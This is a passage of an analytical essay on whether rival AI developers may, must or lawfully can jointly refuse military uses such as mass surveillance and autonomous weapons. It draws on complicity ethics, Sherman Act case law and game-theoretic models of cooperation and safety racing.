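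Two of Kutz's other cases are closer to AI. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them are used to make land mines. In the other, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, uses Defense Department funding to work in a university laboratory on a technology that will probably go into weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz rejects this defence because her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and he thinks she could not sincerely believe otherwise. Pauer-Studer doubts the claim about sincerity, since some people easily separate a job from its purpose in their minds. She would ask whether Miriam's description of her work is coherent given what the institution does, regardless of what Miriam believes.

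A general-purpose model is a harder case than a control module, because the same model can sort maintenance records or sort citizens for surveillance. A developer that sells it for maintenance does not obviously intend to participate in surveillance. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend Kutz's principle to people who participate knowingly, even if they make no causal contribution. On a classified network, however, the developer may not know how the military uses its model, and a rule that blames only those who know would give it a reason not to ask about those uses.

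Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin avoid this problem by including people who should have known. Their 2013 book measures how much blame an accomplice deserves, and *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how freely the accomplice acted and how much it knew. Badness is how wrong the main act was, contribution is roughly how much the accomplice's help mattered, and shared purpose is how far the accomplice wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. Suppose each can range from 0 to 1, and a developer freely and knowingly supplies a model for a surveillance programme that it does not support. With responsibility at 1, badness at 0.8, contribution at 0.5 and shared purpose at 0, its blame is 0.4. If a rival stood ready to replace it, its contribution might fall to, say, 0.2, which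 would reduce its blame to 0.16. If the government compelled it to supply the model, its responsibility and its blame would both be 0, though it would still be complicit. These numbers are invented to illustrate how being replaceable could reduce blame without removing it. Even that reduction may be too generous. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of a sniper who kills a target while a backup assassin stands ready, and still counts the sniper's contribution as essential. The developer corresponds to the sniper and the waiting rival to the backup.

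Unlike Kutz, Gardner thinks an accomplice must make some causal contribution. But he counts help that the wrongdoer could have done without, as long as it did help. So the developer of a model that analysts used to track people would be a contributor on his view too.

A company that would refuse work to prevent harm has less reason to do so if its replacement would do the job just as well. Replaceability does much less to weaken a company's reason not to take part in harm. The novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn gave that kind of reason in his Nobel lecture when he said that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover distrusted it because a person can avoid doing wrong while others suffer as a result. If Anthropic's refusal led the Pentagon to a less careful supplier, the people whom that supplier failed to protect suffered for it. A company therefore has good reason to find out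 who will replace it, and to prefer refusing jointly with others to refusing alone.

### National defence and soldiers' tools

A company that enjoys a country's protection has some duty to help defend it, particularly if few others can supply what the defence needs. Soldiers also risk their lives on orders from an elected government, and can reasonably object if a supplier's scruples leave them with worse equipment than their enemy's. Amodei accepts much of this. Scientific American quoted him as supporting national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

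More accurate weapons can also spare civilians. Syrian rebels used home-made catapults to throw explosives, and Christensen observes that modern artillery would have been considerably more accurate. In one of his thought experiments, Anne and Ben can each throw a gun to Chris, who will shoot at a suicide bomber in a crowded market. The shot will harm too many bystanders whichever gun he uses, but Anne's is more accurate, and Ben will throw his if she does not throw hers. Christensen thinks it is plausibly permissible for Anne to throw hers. He adds that accurate weapons also help unjust forces get what they want, so the argument is strongest for a supplier with good reason to trust its customer.

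Glover also warned that a country that asks only what would happen if everyone disarmed might disarm alone and be destroyed. Four American developers could jointly refuse to build autonomous weapons, but their country would still be acting alone if its adversaries built them.

These claims support some military uses much better than others. Soldiers need equipment that works, and they have as much reason as anyone to fear a drone that picks the wrong target. It is harder to see how a file on every American would help a soldier in the field. Such files might help catch spies or terrorists, but that goal justifies searching for suspects better than it justifies watching everyone.

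### The danger of a moral cartel

A customer refused by one company can buy elsewhere, but not if the few companies that make the best models refuse together. Heath's theory counts against a joint refusal because it treats taking advantage of market power as one of the main forms of business misconduct. Good intentions would not remove the problem, because companies that could jointly refuse to help with surveillance this year could jointly refuse to help defend an unpopular ally next year. People who supported the first refusal might then find the companies' power alarming.

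A cartel would also spread the gaps in its members' rules. Anthropic's limits don't cover AI that speeds up or expands killing without making it autonomous, as Crisis Response Journal complained, and Small Wars Journal called the company's ethics selective. If all the developers adopted the same two limits, people might assume everything else is acceptable.

The core democratic objection to supplier limits is that nobody elected the companies to set them. Each company may decline work that it thinks is wrong, but companies acting together need some justification for closing off a choice that the law leaves to the government. That justification is stronger if the limit is narrow and public, if the people it protects are outside the industry, and if the companies would give way to a clear decision by Congress. They would then stop organising a joint refusal, though each company could still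 decline the work itself.

### What companies may do, what they must do, and what each owes alone

People who defend joint restraint often fail to separate three conclusions: that rivals may agree on a limit, that they must try to, and that each must keep the limit even if the others do not. If rivals have a duty to try to agree, they are also morally permitted to agree. But neither conclusion settles what a company owes when no other company joins it. It might have a duty to refuse alone even where the law forbids it to agree on a limit with its rivals. If its refusal alone would achieve nothing, it might be free to give in, even though the companies together ought to refuse.

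In the clearest kind of mass surveillance, an agency uses AI to build files on Americans whom it does not suspect of anything. It is ethically permissible for developers to jointly refuse to supply AI for this, because the refusal would benefit people outside the industry, the national defence case for such surveillance is weak, and Congress could still publicly overrule the developers.

Whether developers must try to refuse jointly depends on the cost. Christensen holds that anyone who can rescue others from severe harm at reasonable cost must do so. For companies of this size, losing one of the 2025 contracts is probably a reasonable cost, but a designation that endangers much of their other business may not be. A company would lose much less by stating its limit publicly, asking the government to write the same limit into every contract, and supporting a law. A developer that thinks such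 surveillance gravely wrong and does none of these things has failed in a duty, even if it could not lawfully have made a pact.

Once companies have a legitimate agreement, fairness gives each of them another reason to keep it. Glover distinguished shirking that burdens others, such as no longer helping to push a car, from shirking that does not, such as staying home on election day. A developer that breaks a joint limit burdens its rivals, who then lose business by keeping their word. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) adds that shirking may be unfair even when it burdens nobody.

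A company's duty to refuse, even if its rivals don't, is also strong for surveillance. It can't easily argue that it is better for a careful developer to do this work, because the harm comes from surveillance that works as intended. A better model might misidentify fewer people, but it would also build more detailed files on everyone it tracks. A company that believes the practice is wrong should therefore refuse even if its rivals accept, though it may have an excuse if it gives in to a threat against its whole business.

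The companies may agree not to supply models for autonomous weapons that attack people until the models pass a demanding reliability test. A permanent joint ban is harder to defend because such weapons might one day protect soldiers and civilians better than human operators do, and because the companies would be settling a question on which reasonable people disagree.

Developers must at least be honest about failures. Heath counts exploiting a buyer's ignorance as misconduct, and a developer would do that if it knew its model often misidentified targets and kept quiet to win a sale. Developers have a duty to warn the Pentagon regardless of any agreement. They also have good reason to warn each other when the same fault could affect several models, because a rival's customers and the people near their targets would be in danger too.

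A developer that thinks its own model is unfit to choose targets must refuse that use even if every rival accepts it. The decision is harder if the military will field the weapon anyway, with a model that would kill more civilians. The developer is then in roughly Anne's position, and supplying the better model may be the lesser evil. It would need strong evidence that the military would field the weapon regardless and that its own model was safer. Lepora and Goodin would still expect it to admit that it had contributed to a wrong.

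## Whether competition law lets rivals agree on limits

An agreement among AI developers to limit military uses may be illegal even if it is ethical. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion since 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. The Justice Department can prosecute or sue violators, and customers, including the federal government, can sue for three times what an illegal agreement cost them. AI companies that jointly refused a Pentagon contract term would therefore risk prosecution by the same government that wanted to buy from them.

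Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Anthropic did not violate it by refusing the Pentagon's terms on its own, and OpenAI, Google and xAI could each have legally refused for their own reasons. Companies risk violating it when they promise each other to refuse.

### Condemned outright or weighed case by case

Courts condemn some agreements between competitors "per se", meaning without considering the reasons for them. Price fixing is the standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts treat agreements to limit output the same way because they are so likely to harm competition.

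Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing choice. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. A benefit to public safety does not necessarily count, because courts are judging the agreement's effect on competition.

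### Public safety as a defence

Suppose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed not to sell the Pentagon a model under any contract that allowed mass domestic surveillance. They would probably say that competing for such contracts endangers the public.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its members from competitive bidding, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and badly designed structures that could kill people. Justice John Paul Stevens called this a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. The lower court had not decided whether the danger was real, and Stevens agreed that it did not need to. Congress had already chosen competition, and an industry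 that thought itself a special case could ask it for an exemption.

The AI companies could point out that their pact would leave them free to compete on price. But the Court's reasoning covers any claim that competition itself is too dangerous, and in a 2021 case about college athletes the Court repeated that worthy social aims do not excuse a restraint of trade. Felstead suggests that judges might treat frontier AI more charitably because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. This seems optimistic, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

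A reliability standard has better prospects under competition law. Stevens accepted that some professional rules promote competition, and a common test of how often models misidentify targets could do so by letting the Pentagon compare models. An agreement not to sell any model that failed the test would be harder to defend, because the Pentagon could read the results and decide for itself whether to buy.

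### Refusing government work together

*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is closer to the imagined pact because the customer was a government. About 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., regularly defended poor people accused of crimes, and the city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983 they agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more. The courts could not manage without them, and the city agreed within about two weeks to pay $35 an hour for all their work.

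The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, charged the lawyers with an illegal boycott. Stevens, again writing for the Court, was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that higher ones had improved the defence of the poor, but he held that the boycott was still illegal per se. The lawyers could publicise their cause and lobby the city, but they could not jointly refuse work until it raised their fees.

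AI companies refusing surveillance work would also be cutting off a government until it changed its terms. However, they would not be asking for more money, and most would be giving up revenue. Because of that difference, a court might not condemn their refusal automatically, but they would probably still lose. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, who wanted to check whether treatments were necessary. The Court declined to condemn this refusal outright but still ruled against the dentists, because together they had denied their customers something those customers wanted. The dentists argued that insurers would misuse the X-rays, but the Court rejected that defence. AI companies would be making a similar argument, that the Pentagon would misuse its data on Americans.

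### Political boycotts

The companies might argue that their refusal was political, not commercial. The main precedent is *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). In 1966 Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants after local officials rejected their demands for racial equality. The merchants sued, and a state judge ordered the boycotters to pay about $1.25 million. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott but not the violence that accompanied it.

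A pact against mass surveillance would share the Port Gibson boycott's aim of protecting citizens' rights against their own government, but AI companies are rival sellers, whereas the boycotters were customers seeking equal treatment. In the Trial Lawyers case, Stevens stressed that the boycotters had wanted no special advantage. Even an AI company that sincerely objects to surveillance would benefit from knowing that its competitors could not take the contract it had turned down. The employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" could rely on *Claiborne Hardware* much more safely than their employers could.

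No court has decided a case about companies jointly refusing a military-use term, so the outcome is uncertain. But the companies would need a judge to extend *Claiborne Hardware* to competing sellers or to accept a safety defence that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused, so a careful lawyer would advise them not to sign such an agreement.

### Forms of cooperation by legal risk

Much of what a safety norm needs is lawful without any such pact.

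| Form of cooperation | Legal position | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company refuses on its own | No agreement, so Section 1 does not apply | Very low |
| Companies lobby together for a law | Largely protected, even if the law would hurt a rival | Very low, unless they are really negotiating a sale |
| Each company publishes its own limits | Lawful unless the statements become an exchange of promises | Low |
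| Companies share test methods | Rule of reason | Low if they share only technical information |
| A standards body sets a common test | Rule of reason | Moderate if members rig the test or agree not to sell what fails it |
| Companies agree not to sell | Possibly illegal per se | High |

Published policies become legally risky when companies make them conditional on each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager in Texas sent the same letter to eight film distributors, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received it. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without any evidence that they had spoken to each other. A court could have drawn a similar conclusion if the heads of Google and OpenAI had both answered their employees' letter with "we will refuse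 if they do". It would have been much safer for each to promise to refuse regardless of what the other did.

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 depends on this distinction. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four paying AI subscribers accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development. Their main evidence is an essay Amodei published on September 12 and the public replies from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who agreed with it the same day. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for regulation (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Publicly endorsing an idea is weaker evidence of an agreement than complying with a common demand, as the film distributors did. Still, the suit gives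 companies a reason to be cautious about endorsing each other's limits.

Competitors that lobby the government together have strong protection from antitrust law. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were therefore fairly safe from antitrust liability when they sent the White House joint comments on its testing framework. A joint letter to the Pentagon about contract terms is less clearly protected, because the government is also a buyer. A federal appeals court held in 1970 that the protection did not cover a swimming-pool company's efforts to get its own specifications into public contracts, though other courts have doubted that exception.

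OpenAI's request that the Pentagon offer its terms to every developer avoids most of these problems. If the Pentagon chose to offer them all the same limit, each company would be agreeing with its customer, not its rivals. OpenAI's reported reluctance to consult Anthropic was reasonable, because discussing which clauses to refuse could have become evidence of a conspiracy.

Shared testing carries less antitrust risk because it usually gives customers more information without removing anything from sale. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead also suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and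 Anthropic used only publicly released models when they evaluated each other's systems in 2025. If so, the law is discouraging tests of unreleased models. Such tests would be more useful because the developer could fix problems before release.

Companies can misuse standards bodies to shut out competitors. When a fire-safety association considered approving plastic conduit for electrical wiring, steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join it and vote no. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel makers had no immunity from antitrust liability. An AI standards body dominated by the four developers could write a reliability test that only their own models passed.

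Enforcement creates a further difficulty. Felstead considers a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, and its rivals pause work on similar ones. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself, higher if each makes a separate contract with the same auditor, and highest if they sign a formal agreement. Felstead observes that features that make a pause work, such as verification and consequences for leaving, also help to prove an illegal agreement. The same would be true of a pact on military use. Companies can lawfully come to expect certain conduct from each other, but they take a legal risk if they promise it or punish a rival for departing from it.

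### Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic formed Project Glasswing, an alliance with more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Its members received exclusive access to an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the alliance might violate Section 1.

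Singh had two main concerns. The first was that large companies were exchanging technical data and best practices in private, which could lead them to align their market behaviour too. The second was that the alliance left out their competitors. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while makers of rival browsers could not, and CrowdStrike had an advantage over smaller security firms. Singh thought a court might treat this as a concerted refusal to deal, which can be illegal per se.

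The first concern is easier to support. Anthropic generally has the right to choose who gets its own model. That choice would become a group boycott only if the members had agreed to keep others out, and Singh does not show that they did. Glasswing also gave its members a tool they would not otherwise have had, whereas a refusal to sell takes one away from a customer. Glasswing is therefore a much better legal model for sharing information about faults in military AI than for agreeing on what the military may do with it.

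Singh's remedy was a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic to companies that wanted to cooperate on medical supplies. A favorable letter makes a federal case unlikely, but it does not prevent private lawsuits or bind state attorneys general.

### The inquiry and the request for a waiver

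On February 23, 2026, four days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into whether to issue new guidance on collaboration between competitors. They had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines in December 2024, leaving companies less sure which projects officials would tolerate.

Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, asked the agencies in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* to protect joint safety testing, common ways of reporting incidents and measures to prevent misuse. The proposal would not protect bare agreements on price, output or which customers to serve. Even a proposal this favorable to collaboration would therefore probably not protect a joint refusal to sell to the Pentagon. The International Center for Law & Economics argued in its comment that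 legal uncertainty does most of its damage by leading companies to narrow, delay or abandon projects. That is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody keeps a list of such projects.

The agencies were still working on the guidelines on July 1, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had apparently not finished by mid-November, when the Chamber's panel of antitrust experts was still debating whether AI companies needed guidance.

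The companies had meanwhile asked for more than guidance. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay at issue in the lawsuit, that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He proposed "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the leading companies wanted to keep out competitors.

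FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse", and Huamani quoted Republican senator Josh Hawley as saying "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most members of the Chamber's panel also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One member thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety against competition at all.

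These requests were about the pace of development. A waiver for "safety conversations" might let companies compare how their models fail, but it would not obviously let them agree to refuse a military customer. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That seems right for testing and incident reports, which carry little legal risk, but much less so for limits on use.

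### Voluntary agreements under Section 708

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, also offers competitors a way to cooperate legally. Section 708 of the act lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparedness, and invites companies to develop an agreement.
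2. Government officials chair the meetings and keep a full transcript, while antitrust officials monitor the work.
3. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose.
4. Companies that follow the approved agreement gain a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. It lasts up to five years unless the government renews it.

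The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The Maritime Administration has a longer-running agreement under which shipping companies plan together how to carry military cargo in a crisis. In that case the Pentagon is the customer, and the companies cooperate to give it more of what it needs.

The process could suit development norms for military AI. Developers with cleared staff could compare failures on classified networks and agree on a common reliability test, and the Pentagon would benefit from both. An informal government request would protect developers less. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that federal officials knew of it and tacitly approved. Six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott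 and Hendrycks, 2026) described as voluntary. That accord is not by itself an antitrust exemption either.

Section 708 is much less promising for use limits, because the government that grants the protection is also the buyer. An official would have to certify that national defence requires companies to withhold a lawful use of AI from the military. The current administration, which has ordered agencies not to let suppliers block their systems, is very unlikely to do that. A later administration might, but the government could still end the agreement, and companies that kept refusing together after that would lose their protection.

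A statute would not have this weakness. Felstead points out that companies are not conspiring when they obey a legal mandate, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required the conduct. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines such a law for risk assessments, testing and the pace of development. Congress could also limit use by prohibiting the Pentagon from buying AI for mass domestic surveillance, and the four developers could lawfully lobby together for that ban.

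## Whether rival companies can hold a common limit

A waiver or a new law could let developers agree on a limit for military use, but it could not make them keep the agreement. Each company could still gain by taking the contracts its rivals had refused. Whether a common limit would last depends on the size of that gain and on what each company expects the others to do.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

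In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example in game theory, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore talk and spend longer in prison than if they had both kept quiet. Reassurance doesn't help, because a suspect who is certain the other will keep quiet still does better by talking.

In a coordination game, each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter should go after the stag if they expect the other to help, and otherwise settle for a hare. Both outcomes are stable because neither hunter would want to change plans alone. If both are hunting hares, reassurance that the other will help can be enough for them to hunt the stag together.

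AI companies might reach a common limit just by making their positions known if they are in a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change what they gain or lose by keeping to it.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this reasoning to safety. All three worked at OpenAI. They argued that companies racing each other may all spend less on safety than they would like, and that a company will cooperate only if it expects to do better that way, given how likely it thinks its rivals are to cooperate too. Five things make cooperation more attractive:

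- **High trust:** the company is more confident that its rivals will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** it gains more if everyone cooperates.
- **Low exposure:** it loses less if it cooperates and its rivals do not.
- **Low advantage:** it gains less by exploiting its rivals' cooperation.
- **Shared downside:** it does worse if nobody cooperates.

Repeated dealings also help companies hold a common limit, because they can reward each other for keeping it and retaliate when someone breaks it. This makes a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, in which each company does best by cooperating if the others do. But Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a single round, with little chance to reward or retaliate.

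### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, three identical companies sell AI to one military buyer, and all three want their contracts to limit surveillance.

- If the buyer accepts the limit, each company earns 200.
- If all three hold out for the limit, the buyer concedes half the time. Otherwise it refuses and penalises each company 100.
- A company that accepts the buyer's terms crosses its own limit. This costs it an amount c, which covers lost customers, resignations and its own moral objections.
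- If only one company accepts, it earns M, less c, and the buyer penalises each of the others 100.
- If all three accept, each earns 200, less c.

If the companies all keep the common limit, each gets 50 on average (half of 200 minus half of 100). A company that breaks it gets M − c instead, so the limit is stable if c is at least M − 50.

When all three accept, each gets 200 − c, and a company that refused alone would lose 100. Accepting together is therefore stable if c is at most 300.

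M might be 600 if a company that accepted alone could take all the work the three would have shared, or 300 if it could handle only half.

| Cost of crossing the limit (c) | Stable outcome if M = 600 | Stable outcome if M = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 250 | All accept | All accept |
| 250 to 300 | All accept | All hold or all accept |
| 300 to 550 | Some accept and some hold | All hold |
| Above 550 | All hold | All hold |

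With M at 600, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma whenever c is between 150 and 300. They would all be better off if they all held the limit, but each does better by accepting. When c is between 300 and 550, a company that learns its rivals will hold the limit has a reason to accept.

The companies are in a coordination game only when M is 300 and c is between 250 and 300. Suppose c is 275, and a company believes its two rivals will either both hold or both accept. It should hold if it thinks they are more likely than not to hold. If c is 260, it needs to be 80% sure they will hold, and if c is 290, 20% is enough. In this narrow range, the outcome depends on what each company knows about the others' intentions. Elsewhere in the example, that knowledge cannot turn a joint acceptance into a lasting joint refusal.

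### How the Pentagon bargained

In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that the Pentagon was arguing with Anthropic in public while negotiating separately with its other three suppliers, OpenAI, Google and xAI, over classified work. A senior administration official said one of those three had already accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level, and another source identified it as xAI. The official was confident the other two would follow, but people familiar with those talks said this was far from clear. Axios also reported an acknowledgement that the fight with Anthropic was useful for setting the tone of the other negotiations.

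These tactics would change several numbers in the example at once. News that one company has accepted makes the others less confident that a limit will hold. A public threat against Anthropic shows them what they could lose by holding out, and officials made the threat larger by saying they would force Anthropic's vendors to cut it off too. Defense One reported that some officials anonymously promised to make the company "pay a price". Emil Michael was friendlier in public and said the Pentagon wanted all four companies. But he also wanted all four to hear the same principle, that the military must be able to use any model for every lawful purpose.

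The one serious weakness in the Pentagon's position was that Claude was then the only frontier model on its classified systems, where it ran through a partnership with the data company Palantir. A senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. A joint refusal would have had its best chance of succeeding then.

By May 1 the department had classified agreements with eight other companies. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms*, which did not count Oracle, reported that defence officials wanted to avoid depending on "any one single company or set of limitations". Not all of the eight could replace Anthropic, but OpenAI, Google and xAI could offer frontier models, so the Pentagon had much less reason to give in to any one developer.

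### Whether knowing the others' positions would have helped

The employees' letter "We Will Not Be Divided" claimed that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". This is true in a coordination game, where each company would hold the limit if it knew the others would, but xAI had made that situation less likely before the letter appeared. It had never objected to any lawful use, and it was the only frontier developer to bid fully in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI's bid was limited to turning voice commands into digital instructions. xAI probably had very little to lose by crossing the limit, so learning its rivals' positions would not have changed its answer.

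An outside company willing to supply the buyer also makes it harder for the others to hold the limit. Suppose the three companies in the example are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the buyer can turn to xAI if they refuse. If this cuts the chance that the buyer concedes from a half to a quarter, holding together is worth −25 to each company instead of 50. With M at 300, holding together is then stable only if c is at least 325, and there is no longer a range in which knowledge could determine the outcome.

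The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* was more hopeful about a joint refusal. It argued that xAI did not have the best technology, so a refusal by the other leading developers would have left the Pentagon with far fewer options. In its view, OpenAI undercut Anthropic by going ahead alone. In the example, this argument works if the chance of a concession stays above one in three. The chance may have been that high in February, when a joint refusal would have left the Pentagon to rely on xAI's Grok alone. But the department's decision to cut off Anthropic suggests that it was willing to accept serious disruption to avoid conceding the principle.

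OpenAI's conduct is a better test of the letter's claim. It signed a day after Anthropic's public refusal, so it knew Anthropic's position. But Sam Altman's endorsement of Anthropic's red lines did not commit OpenAI to giving anything up, and the government had already dropped Anthropic when OpenAI signed. OpenAI's leaders may also have believed that their wording kept the limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic knew each other's principles better than each other's terms with the Pentagon. Altman said he did not know exactly what the Pentagon had offered Anthropic, but thought Anthropic should have accepted if it was offered the same final terms as OpenAI. The chief executives also had little trust in each other. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei had called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and accused him of "dictator-style praise to Trump". Altman replied indirectly that it was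 "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. OpenAI's deal caused some of this hostility, but the hostility would still make any later private assurance between them less believable.

The simplest explanation for the outcome is that the companies had very different amounts to lose by crossing the limit. xAI had almost nothing to lose, while Anthropic would have lost more by crossing it than by giving up the contract and taking the threatened penalty. OpenAI and Google were probably in between. Better information could have affected only those two companies' decisions.

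### More rivals and closer races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a related problem, in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

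The teams also feel some enmity e towards each other. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. These effects balance when the safety level s = μ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams and s cannot exceed 1.

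With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. If enmity is halved with two teams, both take full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

This race can become more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. For the same two teams with full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This is consistent with the employees' letter, which was about what companies were willing to do, not how capable their models were. But it suggests that rivals who want to cooperate should be more open about the limits they set than about their capabilities.

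The racing model fits development norms better than use limits, since a company does not build models faster by allowing them to be used for surveillance. Still, the Pentagon's search for more suppliers gives each supplier more rivals for the same work, and in most versions of the model, adding rivals raises the risk.

### Pledges that carry a penalty

Companies might escape a prisoner's dilemma by promising to act safely and accepting a punishment if they break the promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this with pairs of developers racing for a large prize. In the model, unsafe developers work faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

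The results depend on the probability of disaster. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, it is better for everyone if that probability is below about 33%. Above about 78%, developers choose safe work without outside pressure. Between these levels, everyone would be better off if all developers worked safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway.

Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers promise to work safely, with the promise taking effect only if both made it. If a developer broke the promise, either its partner or an outside institution slowed it down. A developer that openly refused to promise faced no punishment. Unsafe work became less common in the middle range, and developers stayed free to take risks where risk-taking was better for everyone. In much of the middle range, the most successful developers worked safely only with a partner that had also promised, and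 punished it if it cheated. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher just as much, some developers could make the promise, break it and survive.

Han and colleagues' results support public pledges with penalties much more than pledges alone. In the 2026 dispute, nobody had both the power and the will to punish a company for dropping its limit. The Pentagon had the most power, but used it against the company that kept its limit. Rivals that tried to punish a company together for dropping its limit would have risked an antitrust case.

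### Customers and staff

Customers did briefly punish OpenAI. Some critics urged ChatGPT users to switch to Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on February 28, the day after OpenAI announced its deal.

The best figures come from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on February 28 from the previous day. One-star reviews rose by 775%. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13% that day and another 5% on March 1. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on February 27 and 51% on February 28, and on March 2 they passed ChatGPT's for the first time.

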